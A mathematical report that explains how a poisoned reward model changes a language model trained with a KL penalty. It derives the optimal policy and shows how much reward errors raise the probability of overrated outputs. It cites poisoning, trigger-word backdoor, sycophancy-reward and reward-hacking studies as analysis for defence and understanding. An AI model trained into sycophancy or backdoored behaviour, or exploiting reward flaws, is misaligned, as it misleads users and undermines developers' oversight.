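# How a Poisoned Reward Changes a Language Model Trained with a KL Penalty

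## Background: reward training, the KL penalty and a poisoned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using a numerical score, the reward, as a proxy for human judgement. Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Most implementations also subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the language model's behaviour moves away from its starting point. This penalty is usually a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

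A poisoned reward scores some set of answers too high. An attacker may have tampered with the training data, or the developers may have made a mistake in building the reward. Training makes the overrated answers more likely, and the KL penalty limits the increase. The optimum of the penalized objective has an exact formula, so we can calculate the increase from the size of the error, the probability of the affected answers before training and the weight of the penalty.

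### Policies and reward models

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For example, if each token in a ten-token answer has probability one half, the answer has a probability of about 0.001. For a prompt x, the model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible output y, and these probabilities sum to one.

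In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In a classic control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place. RLHF is simpler. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the standard setup treats the complete answer as one action, which is rewarded as a whole and does not determine the next prompt, since prompts come from a dataset. The policy is therefore the language model, which gives a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt.

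The reward model is a second network. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that returns a single number, and train it on comparisons between answers. Liu and colleagues give an example of a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. When asked to name South Africa's president, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The human judge preferred the second answer. According to Lambert, the reward model for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, was trained on data covering about 33,000 prompts.

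Turning such choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the probability that a person prefers output y₁ to output y₂ is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Under this rule, two outputs with equal rewards are each preferred with probability one half. An exercise in Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses rewards of 3.0 and 1.2, a difference of 1.8, which gives a probability of about 0.86 that the first output is preferred. Each unit of difference multiplies the odds of preference by e, about 2.72, so the rule gives the reward a scale. Training searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The rule only approximates how people judge text, though Lambert considers it a useful approximation.

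Many current models also train on verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code against tests and returns 1 or 0. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same penalized objective for both kinds of training, which differ only in the source of the reward.

### KL divergence and the training objective

The reference model, π_ref, is the language model before reward training, usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

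KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where the sum runs over all outputs. It is the average log ratio of new to old probability, with each output weighted by its new probability. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.001 and B a probability of 0.999. A policy that gives each outcome one half has a divergence of

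0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 3.107 − 0.346 ≈ 2.76.

A policy that raises the probability of A only to 0.01 has a divergence of 0.01 × ln(10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999), or about 0.014. A rare outcome can therefore become ten times as likely while the KL divergence stays small, because the large log ratio is multiplied by only 0.01. The same calculation applies to two large groups of outputs if training scales all the probabilities within each group by the same factor.

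KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, although researchers often call it "KL distance". If the policy gives each of two outcomes, A and B, probability one half and the reference model gives A only 0.001, the divergence is 2.76. If the two distributions are swapped, it is 0.69. The direction used in RLHF heavily penalizes a policy that moves substantial probability onto outputs the reference model rarely produces.

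With these pieces, the objective for one prompt is to choose the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where E is the average over outputs drawn from π, and β is the KL coefficient, the weight of the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. In practice, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, developers subtract β · ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] from the reward of each sampled answer. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 units of reward if β is 0.1, and 1.15 units if β is 0.5.

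Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty mainly on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data. The penalty also preserves variety, since maximizing reward without it can lead the policy to a single high-scoring answer. Lambert reproduces an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) that shows the reward model's limits. Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer produced gains on the other.

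The KL penalty does not correct a wrong reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a last-resort hedge that limits how far the policy can move towards a bad target. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale training omits the penalty, particularly for long chains of reasoning. Most RLHF implementations still include it, according to the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book. Even in those implementations, the usual algorithms only approximate the maximum of the objective.

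### What makes a reward error a poisoned region

For a given prompt, the poisoned region, A, is the set of outputs that the corrupted reward overrates, and B is the set of all other outputs. Outputs in A usually share some property, such as a particular word, claim or recommendation. In the simplest case, the corrupted reward exceeds the clean reward by a constant δ, called the error size, on every output in A and equals the clean reward on every output in B.

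*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar pair of rewards, which differ only on one set of outputs. Its baseline is the "ground truth" reward, which captures exactly what developers intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the reward used in training. The clean reward in this report is instead whatever reward the developers would have had without the error in question, and it may have other faults.

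An error in the reward changes the best policy only if it differs between outputs to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every output to a prompt raises every policy's expected reward on that prompt by 5, because probabilities sum to one, so the best policy stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds even when the added amount differs from prompt to prompt. They also prove that such a shift leaves every Bradley–Terry preference unchanged, so comparison data cannot reveal it. If an error raises the reward in region A by 2 and everywhere else by 1.5, then δ is 0.5. Lowering the reward throughout B by 0.5 would have the same effect as raising it throughout A by 0.5.

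Random noise weakens the reward signal relative to the KL penalty, but it does not favor any particular kind of wrong answer over the others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards, counts an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, regardless of their other features. Wrong answers then receive an average reward of 0.1 and right answers 0.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7 while the penalty stays the same.

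The experiments in the survey show how much this difference matters. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and it still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant and collapsed when they flipped 30%. Egashira and colleagues gave a checker for arithmetic tasks one specific flaw, which made it accept wrong answers when the word "python" appeared. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Both studies used verifiable rewards rather than learned preference models, so the numbers may not transfer. But the reason for the contrast is general: an error tied to a recognizable feature gives training something consistent to reinforce.

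A reward error can be specific to certain prompts as well as to certain outputs. The training objective is an average over prompts, and each prompt's term depends only on the policy's distribution for that prompt, so the maximum can be found one prompt at a time. If the reward is wrong only for prompts that contain a trigger, such as an unusual word, the optimum changes only for those prompts. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) cites such a case, in which Rando and Tramèr (2024) tampered with human feedback so that models misbehaved when a specific word appeared.

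At the exact optimum, a reward poisoned only on prompts with a trigger changes the model's behaviour only on those prompts. An actual training run may not reproduce this, because real networks use the same parameters for every prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental example. A reward intended to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other outputs to the same problem. Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit may have spread partly because developers reused some of the model's outputs as data in later training.

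### A running example

In an example with one prompt, every output in the poisoned region recommends the same bad product. The reference model produces such an output once in a thousand tries, so the region's reference mass, m, is 0.001. Outputs in the region have a clean reward of −1, and all others have a clean reward of 0. The error size is either 0.5 or 2.

| | Poisoned region (A) | All other outputs (B) |
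|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Clean reward | −1 | 0 |
| Corrupted reward, δ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Corrupted reward, δ = 2 | 1 | 0 |

The Bradley–Terry rule converts these rewards into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another. Under the clean reward, a judge would prefer an answer from A to one from B about 27% of the time. The smaller error (δ = 0.5) raises that figure to 38%, and the larger one (δ = 2) raises it to 73%. The reward still ranks the two kinds of answer correctly when δ = 0.5, so checking only which answer scored higher would not reveal the error. When δ = 2, the bad recommendation scores higher than any other available answer.

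The KL coefficient β is either 0.1 or 0.5, and the choice can change which of two policies scores higher on the objective. With the larger error, the policy from the earlier calculation, which gives A and B probability one half each, has an expected corrupted reward of 0.5 and a divergence of 2.76. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.28, so this policy scores 0.22, while the unchanged reference model scores only 0.001. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 1.38, so the policy scores −0.88 and the reference model scores higher. Neither policy is optimal at either setting.

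## The closed-form optimum and why it is an exponential tilt

For a given prompt, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The formula multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides by the normalizer Z, the sum of these products over all outputs, so that the new probabilities sum to one. This reweighting is an exponential tilt of the reference model. It raises the probability of high-reward outputs relative to low-reward ones, but an output that was very rare under the reference model can stay rare despite a high reward.

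The exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL penalty, which deducts β · ln(π/π_ref) from each output's reward. At the optimum, the reward left after this deduction must be the same for every output. If one output had more left than another, shifting a little probability towards it would increase the objective. Setting r − β · ln(π/π_ref) equal to a constant c and solving for π gives π = π_ref · exp((r − c)/β), and the probabilities sum to one only if c = β · ln Z.

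### Deriving the optimum

This argument gives the right formula but does not prove that no other policy scores higher. To prove that, we rewrite the objective as a constant minus a KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give the proof step by step, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that it relies only on KL divergence never being negative and needs no calculus.

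Both parts of the objective are averages over the policy's outputs, so they combine into one:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref) = E[r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

Because r equals β · ln(exp(r/β)), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

= −β · E[ln(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

The denominator is the tilt before normalization, which equals Z(x) · π\*(y | x). Substituting this and taking ln Z out of the average gives

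= β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π, π\*).

Because β · ln Z does not depend on the policy, the score rises only when the divergence from π\* falls. That divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals π\*, so the tilt is the unique maximizer and the highest possible score is β · ln Z.

The non-negativity of KL follows from the inequality ln(t) ≤ t − 1, which is an equality only at t = 1. With t = π\*/π, it gives

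−KL(π, π\*) = E[ln(π\*/π)] ≤ E[π\*/π] − 1 ≤ 0.

The last step holds because E[π\*/π] is the total probability that π\* gives to the outputs π can produce, which is at most one.

In the running example with the larger error and β = 0.1, Z is about 23.0, so the best possible score is 0.1 × ln(23.0), or about 0.31. The policy that gives regions A and B probability one half each scored 0.22. The shortfall of 0.09 is β times that policy's divergence from the optimum.

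The result requires β to be above zero, because the derivation divides by β, and Z to be finite. Z is always finite if there are finitely many outputs or if the reward has an upper limit. Without such a limit, Z can be infinite. Suppose the reference model produces texts of n tokens with total probability 1/2ⁿ, and the reward is one point per token. Z is then the sum of (exp(1/β)/2)ⁿ over all lengths, which is infinite unless β exceeds about 1.44. Below that value there is no optimum, because policies that favour ever longer texts can raise the score without limit. Real systems cap the length of an answer, which keeps Z finite.

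The proof also allows any probability distribution as a policy, whereas a neural network can represent only some of them. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that the best policy in a restricted family is the one with the smallest KL(π, π\*). The tilt therefore remains the target even when the network cannot match it exactly, though training may stop well short of it.

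### Comparing two outputs

Knowing the formula does not make it easy to sample from the optimum, because Z is a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. The relative probability of two outputs is much easier to calculate. Both share the same Z, so it cancels:

π\*(y₁ | x) / π\*(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β).

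The new ratio is the reference ratio times a factor that depends only on the reward difference and β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to explain why models often produce less varied answers after reward training. They conclude that the objective itself is a common cause, because its optimum often concentrates on a few outputs.

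Linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. Suppose two outputs have equal reference probabilities and their rewards differ by 0.1. At the optimum, the higher-reward output is 1.2 times as likely as the other when β = 0.5, and 2.7 times as likely when β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the factor is exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. A reward difference too small to matter to a human judge can therefore determine almost entirely which of the two outputs the optimal model produces.

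If two outputs have equal rewards, the factor is one and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is common with verifiable rewards, which give every correct answer the same score. A rare correct solution therefore becomes more likely relative to wrong answers, but not relative to more common correct ones.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number. By the end of all but one of the ordinary runs, the model gave only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already produced more often. The optimum would have kept the original ratio, so the formula explains why training didn't even out the two answers, but not why one of them nearly disappeared, unless the original preference was already extreme.

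They then changed the reward to make the optimum balanced. They picked a common good answer z and gave every other good answer y the reward r(z) + β · ln(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)), which exactly offsets y's lower reference probability. Many runs with this reward produced 1 and 2 almost equally often.

An output with a reference probability of zero stays at zero regardless of its reward, because the tilt multiplies the reference probability. Giving it any positive probability would also make the KL penalty infinite. Exact zeros are unusual in language models, which normally assign every token a positive probability.

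### A three-output example

Suppose a model can answer an arithmetic question in three ways. The reference model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time, a brief correct answer 9% of the time, and a correct answer with an explanation 1% of the time. An automatic checker rewards both correct answers with 1 and the wrong one with 0.

At β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies each correct answer's probability by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.389. The tilted weights are 0.9 for the wrong answer, 0.665 for the brief correct one and 0.0739 for the explained correct one. Dividing the weights by their sum, Z = 1.639, gives the optimum. The table also shows results for a larger and a smaller β.

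| Output | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 5 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0.90 | 0.8805 | 0.5491 | 0.0004 |
| Correct, brief | 1 | 0.09 | 0.1075 | 0.4058 | 0.8996 |
| Correct, explained | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0119 | 0.0451 | 0.1000 |

At β = 0.5 the wrong answer is still the most likely one, even though its reward is correct. The optimum has an expected reward of 0.451 and a KL divergence of 0.408, so its score is 0.451 − 0.204 = 0.247, which equals 0.5 × ln(1.639). The reference model scores 0.1. A policy that gives only correct answers, in their original ratio of nine to one, gets the full reward of 1 but has a KL penalty of 0.5 × ln(10), about 1.15, so it scores −0.15.

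Filtering answers from the reference model produces the same distribution. If we draw 1,000 answers, keep all the correct ones and keep each wrong one with probability exp(−1/0.5), or about 0.135, we are left on average with 122 wrong answers, 90 brief correct ones and 10 explained ones. About 55% of the remaining answers are therefore wrong, as in the table.

### Very large and very small β

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches one for every output, so the optimum approaches the reference model. At β = 5, the probability of the wrong answer is only two percentage points lower than under the reference model.

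As β approaches zero, the outputs with the highest reward take all the probability. If several tie, they keep their reference proportions, so the probabilities of the two correct answers in the example approach 0.9 and 0.1. For rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the limit is the reference model conditioned on being correct. Among all policies that never give a wrong answer, this limit has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. In the example its divergence is 2.30, compared with 2.41 for always giving the brief answer and 4.61 for always giving the explained one.

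When β is exactly zero, however, all three of those policies earn the maximum score of 1, so the objective doesn't favor any of them, though even a tiny penalty would break the tie.

As β approaches 0, even a slight difference in reward outweighs the difference in reference probability. Suppose the explained answer earns 1.1 instead of 1. At β = 0.1, the brief answer is still 3.3 times as likely, because its reference probability is nine times higher. At β = 0.01, the explained answer is about 2,400 times as likely. The two are equally likely when the reward difference equals β times the log of the reference ratio, which here gives β = 0.1/ln(9), or about 0.046.

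GX-Chen and colleagues checked such a crossover in a small simulation with 100 possible outputs. One good output had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05, while a rarer one had a reward of 1 and a log reference probability of about −5.95. The formula gives a crossover at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The policies they trained gave the more common output a higher probability than the rarer one at β = 0.15, and a lower probability at β = 0.10.

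### Origins of the formula

The formula is much older than language models. In statistics, an exponential family is a set of distributions, each made by multiplying a base distribution by the exponential of a weighted sum of chosen features and then normalizing. Here the base distribution is the reference model, the only feature is the reward, and its weight is 1/β. In statistical physics, the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution gives each state a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). Reward corresponds to negative energy and β to temperature. The highest attainable score is β · ln Z, a result Dymetman identifies with the Gibbs variational principle, which physicists and probability theorists had long used.

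The version with an explicit KL cost comes from control theory. In an ordinary control problem, the controller chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. Todorov's 2006 conference paper, *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, lets the controller set those probabilities directly, at a cost equal to their KL divergence from the system's uncontrolled behaviour. With this cost, the best controller has an exact formula once the long-term value of each state is known. An exponential change of variables also makes the equation for those values linear, and so much easier to solve. This work already included the rule about zeros. Todorov's 2014 lecture slides, *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, require that a transition with zero probability in the uncontrolled system keep zero probability under control. Dymetman's history of the formula also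 credits Kappen, who reached related results independently in 2005 using path integrals, a technique from physics.

Language model researchers adopted the penalty before they paid much attention to its optimum. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on a reward learned from human choices. They added a KL penalty and either fixed its coefficient or adjusted it to reach a target divergence. According to Korbak and colleagues, that paper mentions the optimal policy only briefly and does not derive it. Korbak and colleagues derived it in 2022 and showed that maximizing the penalized reward amounts to matching a target distribution.

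*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the tilt as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. The ratio formula then has the form of prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. A wrong reward updates the prior in the same way as a right one.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, consider the special case where the reward for a response is the log of its probability under the reference model. The tilt then raises each reference probability to the power 1 + 1/β and normalizes. They report that sampling from such distributions can improve performance on reasoning tasks, but the gain depends on how well the model's confidence agrees with the true reward. In the arithmetic example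 the two disagree, so with β = 1, squaring the probabilities and normalizing raises the wrong answer's probability from 90% to 99%.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · ln Z(x).

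At β = 0.5 in the arithmetic example, the probability of the brief correct answer rises from 0.09 to 0.4058, so β times its log ratio is 0.753. The probability of the wrong answer falls from 0.90 to 0.5491, which gives −0.247. These two values differ by 1, as do the original rewards. Anyone who knows the two policies and β can therefore recover reward differences without calculating Z.

Differences are all that the Bradley–Terry rule needs. Substituting the rearranged formula into it makes Z cancel and leaves

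P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β · ln[π\*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β · ln[π\*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)]).

DPO replaces π\* in this expression with the language model being trained and adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is ordinary supervised training on pairs of answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty is built in because the expression includes the reference model, so DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning stage.

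DPO and reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model aim at the same optimum because reward functions and tilted policies correspond one to one, if rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt count as the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove this assuming that β is positive and the reference model gives every output a positive probability. Finding the policy that best explains the choices is then equivalent to finding the reward that best explains them and taking its tilt. Poisoning therefore affects DPO too, since choices that consistently favour region A raise the policy's implicit reward for outputs there. The equivalence holds for ideal solutions, but a finite set of comparisons leaves the rewards of many outputs undetermined, and the two methods can fill those gaps differently.

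They can also differ in how close they come to the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on writing positive film reviews, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Since both methods optimize the same objective, Rafailov and colleagues attribute the gap to DPO's more efficient optimization.

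## How a reward error multiplies the probability of the poisoned region

A uniform error of size δ on region A multiplies the odds of A at the optimum by exactly exp(δ/β). The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.25. If the clean policy gives A the probability p (the clean mass) and the poisoned policy gives it p' (the poisoned mass), then

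p' / (1 − p') = exp(δ/β) · p / (1 − p).

A reward error of size δ multiplies the odds of the poisoned region by exp(δ/β), which depends only on the ratio of δ to the KL coefficient β. An error of 1 with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, and so does an error of 0.01 with β = 0.001.

### Proof of the odds multiplier

Under the corrupted reward, each output in A has the weight π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) + δ)/β), where r is the clean reward. This is its clean weight times exp(δ/β). Outputs in B keep their clean weights. Dividing every weight by the clean normalizer Z turns the clean weights into clean probabilities, so A has a total weight of p · exp(δ/β) and B has a total weight of 1 − p. The ratio of these totals is the poisoned odds of A, which proves the result. Dividing A's weight by the sum of the two gives the probability itself:

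p' = p · exp(δ/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(δ/β)).

The argument holds for any clean reward, any reference model and any number of outputs in A, as long as the optimum exists. The error raises the probability of every output in A by one factor and lowers the probability of every output in B by another, so the proportions within each region don't change. If nine in ten of the clean policy's rare bad recommendations are one sentence long, nine in ten of the poisoned policy's are too, even if bad recommendations now make up most of its answers.

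The error adds δ/β to the log odds, so separate errors on the same region add up. Errors of 0.5 and 1.5 together have the same effect as a single error of 2, even if their causes are unrelated.

For the running example, in which region A is the recommendation of a bad product, the formula gives these results:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mass, p | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Odds multiplier, δ = 0.5 | 148 | 2.7 |
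| Poisoned mass, δ = 0.5 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Odds multiplier, δ = 2 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 55 |
| Poisoned mass, δ = 2 | 0.957 | 0.0073 |

The clean policy makes the bad recommendation with a probability below the reference model's 0.001 because the clean reward discourages it. The smaller error raises this probability but leaves it below 0.001, since the bad recommendation still scores below the alternatives. With the larger error and β = 0.1, the probability rises from about one in 22 million under the clean policy to 96% under the poisoned policy.

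### How much the probability grows

The odds always grow by the full multiplier, but the probability may grow by less. Dividing p' by p gives

p' / p = exp(δ/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(δ/β)).

The denominator is at least one, so the probability of region A grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). This factor is also at most 1/p, because p' cannot exceed one. When p · exp(δ/β) is far below one, the factor is close to exp(δ/β). When p · exp(δ/β) is far above one, region A has almost all the probability.

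| Clean mass, p | δ/β = 1 | δ/β = 5 | δ/β = 10 | δ/β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00027% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.048% |

The last row gives probabilities rather than percentages except in its final column.

A factor of 22,000 is "bounded" in the sense that, once δ and β are fixed, nothing else about the poison can increase it. The factor is the same whether A contains one sentence or a billion, and whether its outputs are harmless or dangerous. Without a KL penalty there is no such limit, because an error just large enough to give A the highest reward would move all the probability to A, however rare its outputs had been.

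Whether the limit offers any protection depends on p. Suppose people send the same prompt a million times. With p = 10⁻⁶ and δ/β = 10, the expected number of bad answers rises from one to about 21,600. With p = 10⁻¹² and the same δ/β, the chance of getting any bad answers is about 2%. Keeping the poisoned mass below one in a million at δ/β = 10 requires a clean mass below about 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

The clean mass usually differs between prompts, and the overall rate of bad answers depends on how it is spread. Suppose p averages 10⁻⁶ and δ/β is 10 for every prompt. If every prompt has the same clean mass, 2.2% of answers are bad. If instead 1% of prompts have a clean mass of 10⁻⁴ and the rest have none, the rate is 69% on those prompts but only 0.69% overall. In general, when δ/β is the same for every prompt, applying the formula to the average clean mass gives an upper limit on the average poisoned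 mass, because each further increase in p adds less to p' than the one before. The rate on the worst prompt can be far higher than this limit.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, applied the tilt to probabilities from a real model. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, trivia questions in which the user said they believed a wrong answer. They allowed it only two answers, the correct one and the user's. A second copy of the model, prompted to reward agreement with the user, supplied the corrupted reward. The true reward was 0 for the correct answer and −1 for the wrong one. At β = 0.25, the tilt towards the corrupted reward raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%.

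These rates are averages over questions, but we can estimate the size of the reward error by treating the questions as identical. Under the true reward, the error rate would have fallen from 3.1% to about 0.06%. Raising it from 0.06% to 37.7% requires multiplying the odds by about 1,030, which corresponds to a reward error of 0.25 × ln(1,030), or about 1.7. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the optimum directly instead of training the model, so their result illustrates the formula but does not test whether training reaches the optimum.

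### Errors that vary between outputs

A real error rarely has the same size throughout a region. Let e(y) be the error on output y, with values between 0 and δ in A and equal to 0 in B. Each output in A gains a factor of exp(e(y)/β). The odds multiplier for the whole region is the average of these factors, weighted by each output's clean probability. Every factor lies between 1 and exp(δ/β), so the average does too.

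The largest errors dominate this average. Suppose β = 0.1 and the error is 2 on half of A, measured by clean probability, and 0 on the other half. The multiplier is about half of exp(20), or 240 million, the same as for a uniform error of 1.93. A uniform error of 1, which is the average error here, would give a multiplier of only 22,000. If the error is 2 on only 1% of A and 0 elsewhere, the multiplier is 4.9 million, the same as for a uniform error of 1.54. Uneven errors also change the relative probabilities of outputs within A, since the most overrated outputs gain the most.

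Some errors raise the reward of certain outputs and lower the reward of others. If the largest error minus the smallest is D, no output's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(D/β) in either direction. To see this, write the ratio of an output's poisoned probability to its clean probability as

exp(e(y)/β) / E[exp(e/β)],

where E is the average over outputs from the clean policy. The numerator and the denominator both lie between the exponentials of the smallest and largest errors, each divided by β. Their ratio therefore lies between exp(−D/β) and exp(D/β).

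The two extremes cannot occur together. *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (Dong, Durfee and Rogers, 2019) states a sharper form of the rule, in which the logarithms of all these ratios lie in a single interval of length D/β that contains zero. If D/β = 10 and one output becomes exp(7) times as likely, no output can become less likely by more than a factor of exp(3).

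A small bound on a reward model's error can therefore still allow a large change in the odds. If the reward is always within 0.5 of the clean reward, its errors can range from −0.5 to 0.5, so D can be as large as 1, and at β = 0.1 the odds can change by a factor of 22,000. For a given D, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the probability of a single output rises most when its error is at the top of the range and every other output's error is at the bottom. The same argument applies to a region, so a uniform error on A is the worst case for A. The formula for p', with D in place of δ, therefore gives the highest probability of A that any error with range D can produce.

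### A spurious feature in the reward

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the same kind of average for a reward that mixes quality with something irrelevant. The reward is

r = α · q + (1 − α) · s,

where q is the probability that an answer is acceptable, s is the score of a spurious feature, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on acceptability. The spurious feature might be a confident tone that earned high ratings in the training data but has no value to later users. Taking α · q as the clean reward makes (1 − α) · s the error.

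Gans groups answers by their acceptability. A reward without the spurious feature would multiply the weight of each group by exp(αq/β). The spurious feature multiplies it by a further factor, the average of exp((1 − α)s/β) over the reference model's answers in that group. If the feature has the same distribution in every group, this factor is the same for all of them and cancels. The feature then becomes more common after training, but it does not affect the share of answers that are acceptable. It lowers quality when it is stronger among bad answers.

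Gans's example has three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Acceptability, q | Spurious score, s | Reward with α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reference model's average acceptability is 0.743. Reward and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88 across its answers, so there is little sign of a problem in them. But the worst answer has the highest reward, so the trained model's average acceptability approaches 0.4 as β approaches zero.

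Average acceptability begins to decline only at small values of β. At β = 0.1, it is 0.82, higher than under the reference model, because the tilt mostly moves probability from answer 2 to answer 1. At β = 0.01, it is 0.78, and when β is below about 0.0083, it is lower than under the reference model. At β = 0.01, the clean reward alone would give answer 3 a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The reward error is 0.32 larger for answer 3 than for answer 1, which multiplies the odds of answer 3 against answer 1 by exp(0.32/0.01) = exp(32), or about 8 × 10¹³, and raises the probability of answer 3 to 23%.

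### The largest possible change in probability

The probability of A can rise by at most tanh(δ/(4β)), whatever its probability under the clean reward. The function tanh(z) equals (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) and rises from 0 towards 1 as z increases from 0.

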